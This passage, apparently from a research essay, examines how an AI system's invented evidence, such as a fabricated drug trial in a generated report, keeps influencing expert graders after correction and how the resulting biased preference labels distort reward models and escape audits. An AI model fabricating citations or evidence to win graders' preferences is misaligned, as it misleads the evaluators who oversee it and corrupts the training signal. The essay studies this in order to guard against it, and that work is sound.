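The average effect across studies is far smaller than in the original warehouse experiment. In *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the influence of misinformation. The remaining effect was a correlation of only 0.05 in size, which is about a tenth of a standard deviation when the groups are equal. A typical person who had read a false claim and its correction would rely on the claim more heavily than about 54% of people who had never read it, compared with 50% if no effect remained.

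The lingering effect on the physician may be larger than this small average. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, and when the correction was delayed. An invented trial attributed to a real journal looks credible, and a long report may cite it repeatedly. But corrections worked better when they were coherent and fit the audience's worldview, and a physician has no ideological reason to defend a drug interaction.

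*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) used 65 studies to measure how much corrections reduce belief in misinformation. The average correlation was 0.35, but corrections worked better on misinformation that researchers had made up (0.48) than on misinformation already in circulation (0.14). The invented trial resembles the made-up kind because the physician has only just encountered it, but it would come to resemble the other kind if other reports and colleagues began to repeat it.

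Researchers have also disagreed about the difference between what a correction removes and what it leaves in the case of scientific misinformation. A meta-analysis of 75 studies concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation were unsuccessful on average, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure inappropriately pooled two different effects.

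The pooled figure counted whatever a correction removed as positive and whatever remained as negative. If a false claim shifts opinions by 0.8 standard deviations and a correction removes 0.4, the pooled effect is zero, even though the correction has halved the shift. Chan and Albarracin, who had carried out the meta-analysis, put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.50) in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). They defended pooling partly on the grounds that only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects.

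Chan and Albarracin also found signs of publication bias in both directions. Researchers who study corrections seem less likely to publish results when a correction fails, and researchers who study persistence seem less likely to publish results when little of the claim's influence remains. If so, published studies overstate how well corrections work when they compare corrected people with uncorrected ones, and understate it when they compare corrected people with those who never saw the claim.

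### Fabricated evidence in an AI-written article

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the kind of fabrication that graders meet. In its two experiments, 1,223 American adults read an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article and the researchers edited it. In the second experiment, it contained invented experts, statistics and quotations. One passage cited a non-existent professor's talk at a non-existent conference as showing that tax incentives had raised innovation by 30%.

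Some participants saw ChatGPT named as the article's author and others saw a human name. They then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory, which the researchers used to measure reliance on the article, and separately rated their trust in AI-generated information. A control group read a harmless text instead of the article.

The article influenced readers whichever author was named. In each experiment, readers relied on it slightly more when the named author was ChatGPT, but both differences could be due to chance. Naming ChatGPT as the author did not detectably reduce the article's influence, much as Gaube and colleagues found with physicians.

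In the second experiment, the researchers also tested two ways to reduce the influence. A 301-word warning before the article explained that AI tools can be biased and invent statistics, quotations and studies. A 77-word debunking after the article said that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and its evidence largely incorrect, then summarised criticisms of the theory. The table shows how much each group's reliance exceeded the control group's, calculated from the published test statistics assuming equal group sizes.

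| What accompanied the ChatGPT article | Reliance above control, in standard deviations | Share of the article's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 100% |
| Warning before | 0.60 | 70% |
| Debunking after | 0.48 | 57% |
| Both | 0.20 | 24% |

The debunking clearly reduced reliance, but the effect of the warning alone and the difference between the two could have been due to chance. Spearing and colleagues concluded that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but the evidence for this is weak. They could not distinguish the remaining 0.20 from zero, though with about 100 people in each group they could easily have missed an effect of that size.

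Trust in AI and reliance on the article changed separately. By the same calculation, the warning lowered trust by about 0.43 standard deviations and reliance by 0.07 in the first experiment. In the second, it lowered trust by 0.38 and reliance by 0.25. The debunking lowered reliance without a detectable change in trust. A short disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes, tested in the first experiment, had no detectable effect on either.

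A physician could therefore become more suspicious of AI systems in general and still reason from the invented trial. A project that surveyed its graders and found they trusted the system less would learn little about whether they had stopped using a particular false claim.

The experiments have two weaknesses as a test of continued influence. Participants rated statements about whether tax cuts benefit society, not whether the professor's research was sound, so high scores could reflect a surviving belief about the economy even if participants no longer relied on the invented evidence. The debunking also included arguments against the theory, which would probably have lowered agreement even in people who had never read the article. The remaining influence of the fabrications may therefore be larger than it appears in the table.

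Physicians may also respond differently from the public. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warning failed because readers who doubted the source did not know enough economics to find the flaws. A physician warned about invented trials has a better chance of spotting them, at least in her own specialty.

### Judges who exclude evidence and still use it

Judges regularly have to disregard things they know, so studying them is a useful way to test whether professional training helps. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, 2005) gave written cases to American judges at five educational conferences. For each case, a randomly chosen group also saw information that the law required them to ignore. In several cases, the judges first had to rule on whether it was admissible. The table compares judges who did not see the information with those who saw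 it and excluded it or knew that they could not use it.

| Information | Decision | Judges who did not see it | Judges who had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
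| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in a search | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

Judges failed to disregard the settlement demands, the private conversation, the sexual history and the facts covered by the prosecutors' promise. The fraud convictions also seemed to lower damages, although the evidence for that is weaker. Judges ignored the search results and the confession, or were influenced too little for the study to detect. In these two cases, the study had about a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but much less chance of detecting one of 10.

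The last column of the table excludes judges who admitted the information, so the groups are not perfectly comparable. For instance, 13 of the 48 judges who saw the sexual history admitted it. Including them would lower the conviction rate further, from 20% to 17%, so their exclusion did not create the gap.

Wistrich and colleagues could not fully explain why judges succeeded in some cases and failed in others. They suggest that judges may take more care over decisions that an appeal court is likely to examine, such as whether police had grounds for a search. Judges may also assess searches using rules of thumb that leave little room for the outcome to influence them. Even if expecting review helps judges, it may not help with grading, where a physician may have no reason to think anyone will check a particular score.

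Some of this information was true and relevant, though, as was the old loan rate that influenced bankruptcy judges. In the private conversation, the plaintiff admitted that he had never asked for the film credit he was suing over. A judge who used this admission broke a legal rule but probably reached the right conclusion about what had happened, so her judgment was not contaminated.

The physician has no such reason to keep using an invented trial, so the judges' results may overstate how hard it would be for her to disregard it. The sexual history is a closer parallel to the invented trial, since its relevance to consent is doubtful and much of its influence may have come from stereotypes. But the judges knew of a real history, and some may have thought it mattered.

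### Retracted papers

Scientists who cite retracted papers seem to offer a closer comparison, because a retraction withdraws evidence as unreliable. Chan and Jones (2017), in *Countering False Beliefs*, treat the retraction of scientific misinformation as part of the same problem as continued influence. But a citation to a retracted paper does not show that the scientist knew of the retraction and still relied on the paper. She may have downloaded it years earlier and never seen the notice, or she may cite it as an example of bad research.

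A retracted paper has continued influence on a scientist only if the scientist knows of the retraction and still reasons from the findings. Counts of citations after retraction can't measure this because they also include citations by scientists who don't know of the retraction or don't rely on the findings. An experiment could measure it by giving scientists a paper in their own field and telling a random half that the journal had retracted it. Both halves, and a group that never read the paper, would then judge a related claim.

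The two problems need different remedies. Better notices would help scientists who did not know a paper had been retracted, but not those who knew and relied on its findings anyway. Graders are more likely than scientists not to know that evidence has been discredited, because an invented trial has no published paper to which a journal could attach a notice.

A retracted paper may also contain some real observations, so a scientist might defend using part of it. An invented trial contains none.

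### Regrading report A

Suppose the physician gave report A 8 out of 10 because of the trial it cites, and would have given it 5 if it had made the same claim with no citation. Her colleague then tells her that the trial is invented and asks her to grade the report again. She lowers the grade to 5, so she appears to have recovered completely from the fabrication's influence.

But inventing a trial is a serious fault, and if she had known about it from the start she might have given the report a 3, in which case her new grade is two points too high. The penalty for fabrication lowered her grade while the trial's remaining influence raised it, and the grade alone doesn't show the size of either effect. Her overall grade should therefore be compared with those of physicians who knew about the fabrication before they graded the report. For a narrower question, such as how likely the drugs are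 to interact, her answer should be compared with those of physicians who read a version without the trial. Liu and colleagues avoided this difficulty with their peer reviewers by blaming the faulty graph on a technical problem.

In the warehouse experiment, few students blamed the paint and gas when asked directly about the cause of the fire, but many used them to explain the explosions. Similarly, the physician will probably answer correctly if asked whether the trial exists, and she will lower her score for evidence quality. But she may be less careful to discount the trial when scoring criteria that do not mention it, such as whether the warning is urgent enough or whether the report recommends enough blood tests. Asking her to revise only the evidence score would leave those other judgments unchanged.

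A replacement explanation could help if the evaluator had used the invented trial to explain something else. Suppose report A also describes a real patient who bled while taking both drugs, and the trial made their interaction look like the obvious cause. If her colleague can tell her only that the trial was invented, the bleeding still needs an explanation, and the interaction may still be the first one that comes to mind. Showing her that the patient had taken ten times the prescribed dose of one drug would give her another explanation for the bleeding.

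## Carry-over from one graded item to later ones

Report B contains no fabrication, and the physician may not open it until days after finishing report A. Report A can still distort the grade she gives report B. She may apply report A's false claim about the drugs when she grades report B (carry-over of content), or she may check report B less strictly because report A made her trust the system that produced both (carry-over of trust).

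A false fact the physician believes can affect her grading only of outputs where it is relevant, regardless of who wrote them. If she graded 2,700 responses, the average per physician in OpenAI's network, and one in 100 concerned these two drugs, she would apply the false fact about 27 times. Trust in a system can affect how she grades everything she believes that system wrote, on any subject, though perhaps only slightly each time. If trust leads her to look up one citation in ten instead of one in five, the share of fabricated citations she never looks up rises from 80% to 90%.

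The two kinds of carry-over can push the same grade in opposite directions. Suppose report B correctly says that the drugs do not interact but gives a wrong dose, and deserves 6 out of 10. The physician takes off two points for the missing interaction. Because the system seemed reliable, she doesn't check the dose, so she doesn't take off the two points she should have for that error. Her grade of 6 is right, but her comment criticises a correct statement and overlooks a real mistake. An experiment that compared only average grades would not detect this carry-over.

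Now her colleague tells her that the trial does not exist. She goes back to checking doses and finds the error, but she still holds half of her belief in the interaction and takes off another point for it, giving the report a 5. The correction has improved her knowledge and her checking, but her grade is less accurate than before.

### People who kept an AI system's errors

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people go on making an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants judged whether patients had an invented disease from images of tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Mostly dark cells meant disease for half the participants, and mostly light cells did for the other half. Everyone practised until they could apply the rule.

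Some participants also saw a label on each image, "positive" or "negative", which supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the labels themselves and made them correct for every kind of image except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, which were always mislabeled. In the first experiment, none of these images appeared among the first ten, so participants had time to develop some trust in the system, as in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study.

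The first experiment had 169 psychology students, who classified 60 images with or without the labels. In the second, 199 people recruited online did the same and then classified 25 more images without labels. In the third, 197 people classified 40 images with the labels and 40 without, with half of the people starting with the labels. The table shows how often participants misclassified the critical images.

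| Experiment | With the biased AI | Alone, after using the AI | Alone, without having used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | Not tested | 7% |
| Second | 35% | 18% | 6% at first, 5% later |
| Third | 37% | 33% | 7% |

In the second experiment, the labels raised the error rate by 29 percentage points, and 13 of those points (45%) remained after the labels were gone. In the third, 26 of 30 points (87%) remained. The comparison in the third experiment is less clean because the people who had not yet used the AI were at the start of their session, while the others were near the end. But tiredness probably explains little of the gap, since people who worked alone throughout the second experiment did not get worse.

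Vicente and Matute considered two explanations. Participants might have stopped looking closely at the images while they had help and needed time to start again, or they might have learned a wrong rule from the labels. If they had only been slow to pay attention again, their errors should have fallen as they kept working alone, but in the third experiment the errors did not fall.

The pattern of errors also suggests that participants were applying a wrong rule rather than being inattentive. An image with 60% dark cells is as hard to classify as one with 40%, so inattentive people should get both wrong. Participants who had used the AI got the 60% images wrong at most 2% of the time. They behaved as though they had moved the dividing line between healthy and diseased samples from 50% dark cells to near 40%.

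The researchers also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and had never been shown to participants with a label. People who had used the AI put more of these images into the category that its errors favoured than those who had not (2.91 versus 2.15 out of five in the second experiment, and 3.72 versus 2.65 in the third). The AI was no longer giving advice, so trust in its current advice cannot explain this carry-over of content.

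In the second experiment, 58% of the participants who used the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes, as did about 81% of all participants in the third. But a person can know that a system is sometimes wrong without knowing which of her own beliefs to give up. Those who noticed mistakes may also have been the ones who resisted the labels. Individual error rates varied widely, which suggests that some people followed the wrong labels almost every time and others hardly ever did.

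Working alone first did not visibly protect participants, though Vicente and Matute had expected it to help. Participants who had already classified 40 images correctly on their own still misclassified 37% of the critical images when the labels appeared.

The participants were not experts and had learned the rule only minutes earlier, whereas a physician has years of knowledge that might contradict a false claim about drugs. But participants could see the correct answer by looking carefully at the image, while nothing in report B would show the physician whether the drugs interact. The labels came with no supporting evidence, real or invented, and nobody told participants which ones were wrong. The experiments show that an AI system's errors can carry over to later judgments, but not how much of that effect would remain after a specific correction.

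### Marks that follow an earlier performance

A favourable impression of report A could also raise report B's grade directly, even if the physician checks both equally carefully. Researchers call this a halo effect, which *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (2026) defines as a bias in which the quality of one feature unintentionally influences how a grader evaluates others. An impressive citation in report A might earn that report extra marks for clarity or completeness. The effect carries over to report B through the physician's impression of the author.

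Malouff, Stein and colleagues (2014), in *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students*, tested whether a student's performance on one piece of work biases the grading of the next. They randomly assigned 159 university lecturers and teaching assistants to grade a good oral presentation by a student, a poor one by the same student, or no presentation. Everyone then graded the same written work by that student. Graders who had seen the good presentation gave the writing significantly higher marks than those who had seen the poor one. Graders who had seen no presentation gave marks in between, so a good presentation may raise later marks and a poor one may lower them. However, the analysis tested for a trend across the three groups and did not separately compare the middle group with each of the others.

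Such effects are moderate. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 20 studies in which a total of 1,935 graders learned something about a student besides the work being graded, such as the student's ethnicity, appearance or poor earlier performance. This information shifted grades by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point if grades for AI reports have a standard deviation of 1.5 points out of ten. The average covers all these kinds of information, not only earlier performance, but no kind had a significantly larger effect than the others.

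A student's earlier work, unlike their looks, can help predict the quality of their later work. Someone who speaks well about a subject probably writes well about it too, so a lecturer with time only to skim an essay could make a better guess by remembering the student's presentation. But she is supposed to grade the essay, and if the student's reputation affects her mark, the mark no longer measures the essay alone. A good essay by a poor speaker then gets a lower mark than it deserves.

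In Malouff and colleagues' experiment, the good presentation was genuinely good. A closer parallel to the physician's discovery about report A would be graders learning afterward that the student had hired an actor. A halo effect also requires the evaluator to know who the author is, so hiding which system wrote each report should limit it, as it should limit the effect of trust.

### Fingerprints and a false story

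Fingerprint examiners also judge one thing while knowing about another. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man, and several other experts confirmed the match. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used this well-known error to test five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience.

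For each of the five examiners, the researchers found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each examiner their old pair and said it was the pair from Madrid that the FBI had mistakenly matched. The examiners had agreed months before to be tested at some point, but didn't know this was the test. Their instructions were to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

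One examiner again called the prints a match. Three now said they definitely did not match, and another said there was too little information to decide. These experts had accepted a false statement, and it seems to have changed how they read evidence they had once interpreted correctly. The physician makes the same kind of mistake when she lets her belief in the trial affect how she reads report B.

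With only five examiners, the true share who would change their minds could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to nearly 100%. Dror and colleagues also had no group that re-examined old prints without a story, so some of the reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency. And the story left less room for doubt than an invented trial usually does, because anyone who believed that the FBI had matched the pair by mistake already knew it was not a match.

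Later work suggests that such information matters most when the evidence is hard to read. In *A Biased Opinion*, participants compared fingerprints after learning the result of a DNA test in the same fictitious case. The DNA result influenced them more as the comparison got harder. A misleading result made people who were otherwise doing well less accurate, while a correct one helped people who were doing badly. The physician should likewise be least at risk of bias when report B cites strong evidence that she can easily assess, and most at risk when it asserts that no interaction exists without citing any evidence.

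### One expert's error becomes another's evidence

The physician's mistake can also reach people who never read report A. In *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, Dror, Morgan and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens in forensic work. In a bias cascade, the same irrelevant information passes from one stage of an investigation to the next. An officer who learns at the crime scene that the suspect has confessed might later analyse the samples in the laboratory with the confession in mind. In a bias snowball, each biased conclusion becomes a further source of bias. An examiner who knows that DNA from a bite mark matched the suspect may be readier to match the suspect's teeth. A jury then hears the two matches as separate evidence and so counts the DNA twice.

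Both can happen in grading. If the physician pastes the invented trial into the project's shared notes, other graders may rely on it too, which is a cascade. If she instead writes that these drugs clearly interact but doesn't say why, a second physician may treat her opinion as separate evidence.

That could make the fabrication very hard to remove. Suppose the second physician starts with even odds that the drugs interact. She reads report A and multiplies her odds by four because of the trial. She then reads her colleague's comment and multiplies them by three, because she thinks highly of the colleague. Her odds are now 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. If she had known the comment rested entirely on the same trial, she would have stayed at 4 to 1, or 80%.

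When she learns that the trial is fake, she divides her odds by four. This leaves them at 3 to 1, or 75%, although she has no genuine evidence for the interaction. She has removed the trial correctly and kept an expert opinion that she has no reason to doubt, so she is neither clinging to a discredited belief nor failing to process the correction. To correct her fully, someone would have to trace which opinions depended on the trial, and her colleague's comment doesn't mention the trial.

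A second opinion offers less protection if the second expert knows the first one's answer. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, reports that in April 2024 an Oregon court barred testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified a colleague's conclusions, because the second examiner knew those conclusions before starting. A senior grader who sees the physician's score and comment before reviewing report B is in the same position.

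Dror's account of cascades and snowballs is mostly an argument about how known biases would combine. The studies behind it generally test a single step, and Dror acknowledges that few researchers have looked at the whole system. Errors could plausibly grow as they pass between experts, but a sceptical colleague might also stop many of them. In the 2006 experiment, one examiner in five ignored the story entirely.

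### Early impressions that made no difference

The best evidence against a simple carry-over of trust comes from a much larger experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check ten greenhouse gas figures each, which an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. The remaining seven were the same for everyone, and four of those were wrong.

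Whether people began with three good figures or three wrong ones, they were about equally accurate on the last seven and accepted wrong figures about equally often. If early impressions shaped later checking, those who began with good figures should have missed more of the later errors. Those who began with wrong figures rejected slightly more correct ones, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

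The experiment is good evidence that three early items do little to change how people check the next seven. It is weaker evidence about a physician who discovers that a trial is invented, because the crowdworkers had to spot the errors themselves, and a person who misses an error has no reason to trust the system less. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, compared with 82% of misspelt or garbled numbers. Three items may also be too few to change trust. In Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, participants followed the wrong labels more often as the session went on, which could reflect growing trust, although tiredness would have the same effect.

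The experiment could not have detected carry-over of content because each table was about a different company, so believing a wrong figure in one table gave no one a reason to reject a correct figure in another.

A week before the task, Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. A general opinion of AI, formed over years, may therefore affect checking more than a short run of good or bad results does. The sceptics' advantage also depended on the task, since more than half of the last seven figures were wrong. If only one in 100 had been wrong, the sceptics would have had far fewer errors to catch and far more correct figures to reject.

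### Leaning against the previous decision

*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found the opposite of a halo effect among American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. All three groups were less likely to make a favourable decision if they had just made one, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. The tendency was stronger after two similar decisions in a row and among less experienced people, and weaker when people had more incentive to be accurate.

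The researchers' main explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. They model it as drawing balls from a small urn without putting them back. A judge who expects half of her applicants to deserve asylum might imagine a set of six cases, three of them deserving. After granting one, she feels that only two of the remaining five can be deserving, so she starts the next case thinking the applicant has a 40% chance of deserving asylum instead of 50%. This difference hardly matters in a clear case, but it could decide a borderline one.

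The effects were modest. In a preliminary 2014 draft, Chen and colleagues estimated that the bias reversed up to 2% of asylum decisions. If a judge grants half of her cases, a 2% reversal rate would mean that each grant lowers the chance that she grants the next by about four percentage points. Among loan officers on flat pay who approved a moderate share of applications, the bias reversed up to 9% of decisions. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after calling one, and about 3 points less likely when the pitch was near the edge of the strike zone.

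Another possible explanation is sequential contrast, in which an ordinary case looks worse after an excellent one. The draft tested whether an especially strong case made the next decision harsher, after controlling for the previous decision, and found that it did not for judges or loan officers. The 2016 version, however, says that contrast remains possible.

Either explanation predicts that the physician will grade report B lower after grading report A generously, even if report A's trial is real. A low grade for report B alone therefore doesn't show that a false belief has carried over, because she might have given the same grade after any impressive report.

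These findings may be compatible with the halo effect. One asylum applicant's merits reveal nothing about those of the next, who is a stranger, whereas a student's presentation reveals something about the same student's essay. But whether the same person produced both items can't be the whole explanation, because umpires leaned against their previous call even though the same pitcher usually throws both pitches. Graders may also use absolute scores as well as yes-or-no decisions, and a halo may affect the two differently.

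### Trust after the fabrication comes to light

Once the physician knows the system invented a trial, she will probably trust it less. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed humans. This reaction can be excessive, but a single fabrication can also justify a large loss of trust.

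Suppose the physician thinks the system is equally likely to be careful, inventing one citation in 500, or careless, inventing one in 20. She checks a citation and finds it is invented. A careless system is 25 times as likely to produce that result, so her odds that the system is careless should rise from even to 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%. A genuine citation is much weaker evidence of care, because even a careless system gets 19 out of 20 right. She would have to check about 65 more citations, and find all of them genuine, to return to even odds.

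She should therefore check the system's other reports more strictly. She should also review the grades she gave it earlier, when she trusted it too much. If stricter checking uncovers the wrong dose in report B, her grade for that report becomes more accurate, so the change does not count as contamination under the definition.

An evaluator's lower trust in an AI system does harm if she relies on it instead of checking. She might mark down a sound report only because the same system invented trials in an earlier one. She might also reject a real citation after one failed search, when she would previously have blamed the search engine.

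The predictions below rest partly on reasoning, because no known experiment has exposed a fabrication and then measured how experts graded other outputs. They apply when report B comes from the same system as report A, is right about the interaction, and is graded after report A has received a generous grade.

| What carries over | Grade for report B before discovery | Grade for report B after discovery |
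|---|---|---|
| False belief about the drugs | Too low | Still too low if part of the belief survives |
| Trust that reduces checking | Too high if report B has faults she misses | More accurate if she checks more, too low if she marks it down on suspicion |
| Halo from report A | Too high | Too low, if the good impression turns bad |
| Leaning against the last decision | Too low | Too high, if she has just marked report A down |

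An experimenter could separate these effects by changing report B. If report B covers the same drugs but has a human author, a false belief can still lower its grade, but trust in the AI system should not matter. If report B comes from the same system but covers unrelated drugs, trust can still affect its grade, but the false belief cannot. The tendency to lean against the last decision remains in both cases, so to measure it, the experimenter would need to have some physicians first read a report that earned its high grade with a real trial on another subject.

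## What contaminated labels do to a reward model

Once the physician has chosen report A over report B because of an invented trial, her choice becomes one preference label among thousands. The label does not record why she chose A. The formula that links such labels to a reward model's scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

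If A and B have equal scores, the chance that an evaluator prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73.1% if A scores one unit more than B and falls to 26.9% if A scores one unit less. These chances follow an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. Training uses the curve in reverse to infer the score gap from the share of evaluators who prefer A.

### When some experts believe the trial

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, extend the formula to evaluators in different states. The scores for A and B depend on the evaluator's state, and so does the chance of preferring A. The dataset mixes these evaluators, and the reward model fits one pair of scores to the average of their chances.

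They use "state" to mean distress, and they suspect that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, not a finding, and it does not concern fabricated evidence. But the algebra is the same whatever makes evaluators differ, so it can also describe a panel in which some experts have accepted an invented trial and others have not.

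Suppose report A is worse than report B by one unit, so that 26.9% of unaffected experts prefer it. Accepting the trial raises an expert's rating of A by two units. A then looks one unit better than B, and 73.1% of affected experts prefer it. If 20% of experts accept the trial, the share who prefer A is 0.8 × 26.9% + 0.2 × 73.1%, or 36.1%. A reward model trained on these labels still ranks B higher, but by 0.57 units instead of one. If half of the experts accept the trial, the gap disappears, and if more than half do, the reward model ranks A higher.

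The next stage of training can exaggerate the error. Developers usually penalise the second model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score ÷ penalty), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The last column below assumes a penalty of 0.25 and only two possible answers, A and B, which start out equally likely.

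| Experts who accept the trial | Experts who prefer A | Learned score of A minus B | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | −1.00 | 2% |
| 20% | 36.1% | −0.57 | 9% |
| 40% | 45.4% | −0.19 | 32% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 54.6% | +0.19 | 68% |
| 100% | 73.1% | +1.00 | 98% |

When 20% of experts accept the trial, the trained model gives the worse answer about five times as often as it otherwise would, even though the reward model ranks the two answers correctly. When 60% accept it, a narrow majority of experts prefer A, but the model gives A twice as often as the other answer. Real training stops short of this ideal, and real models choose among far more than two answers, so the table illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the size of the effect.

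### Why more graders do not remove the error

If the same 20% of experts had chosen at random instead of believing the trial, 31.5% of all experts would prefer A, and the learned gap would be 0.78. Random choices shrink the gap too, but they cannot push the share who prefer A past 50%, however many experts make them. They also shrink the gaps between all reports alike, so the order stays the same. With only a few labels, A might still come out ahead by chance, but collecting more labels makes that less likely.

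Accepting the trial pushes every affected expert toward A, and collecting more labels does not change the average push. With 100 labels, the observed share who prefer A would typically land within about five percentage points of the biased figure of 36.1%, and with 10,000 it would land within half a point.

Majority voting has the same limitation, because it strengthens whichever way the graders already lean. If none of an item's three graders accepted the trial, taking the majority lowers the chance of a wrong label from 27% to 18%, but if all three accepted it, the chance rises from 73% to 82%.

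Graders who share an influence also provide less information than the same number of independent graders. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, tell developers about as much as 48 independent raters. They chose 0.1 as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real correlation for this kind of work. Graders who have all read the same invented trial would form such a group on any question about the drugs in that trial.

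Measuring agreement between graders does not reveal the problem. In the example, two unaffected experts agree on which report is better 61% of the time. Two experts who have both accepted the trial also agree 61% of the time, but mostly on the wrong report. Agreement falls only when just one of them has accepted it. The rate is then 39%, which a project manager would probably attribute to a hard question.

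Checking a single expert's consistency would also miss the problem and could make it worse. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend training on labels that stay stable over time and when the wording changes, but a physician who firmly holds a false belief would also produce stable labels.

A better test would compare an expert's choices before and after she read a particular report. Public preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the rater, so outsiders can rarely run this test.

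### What an audit can detect in research judgments

Judgments of research are hard to audit because there is often no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test's 92 correct answers are the preferences of researchers who felt strongly confident after discussion and scored one of two proposals at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

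Even on these selected pairs, other researchers agreed with the answers only an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate is rough because it often compares scores from two different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals. Before discussion and filtering, it was 53%, barely above chance.

Suppose fabricated evidence reversed 10% of the labels in a set like this, and an auditor asked unaffected experts to judge the same pairs. Agreement would fall from 77% to about 72%. In a sample of 92 pairs, chance can move the figure by nearly nine points either way, so the auditor would probably miss the drop. She would need about 500 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. For first-pass judgments like those with 53% agreement, the same contamination would lower agreement by only 0.6 points, and she would need more than 50,000 pairs for the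 same chance of detecting it. These calculations assume she knows what agreement would have been without the fabrication, which she normally wouldn't know.

Recordings of the discussions show why agreement is so low. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% to one researcher misreading the text. In another 9%, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion helps in that last case if the earlier work is real. If one researcher has accepted an invented study and describes it to the other, the two will probably agree more afterwards and may both report strong confidence, though TASTE did not test this.

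### Labels swapped on purpose

Wu, who found that annotators rarely noticed when their choices had been switched, also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of a public dataset of 160,800 response pairs, then trained two reward models of different sizes on the altered data. Wu measured signal as the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses in pairs held back from training. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the gap in the smaller model, while halving it in the larger model took 32.6%.

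Swapping labels only slightly reduced accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would probably see no reason to worry.

The halved gap matters less than the damage to rankings, because a developer can compensate for uniformly smaller scores by reducing the penalty. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that random swaps will shrink every gap but leave the order mostly intact. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 20% of held-out pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 questions. The more labels were swapped, the worse the picks scored on the undamaged reward model. With half of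 the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, even though the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

Swapping labels on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model's ranking changed on 40% of held-back pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%. An invented trial would probably also change the most preferences on close pairs. If report A is one unit worse than B, adding two units to A's score raises the share of experts who prefer it by 46 percentage points. If A is five units worse, the same addition raises the share by only 4 points, from 0.7% to 4.7%.

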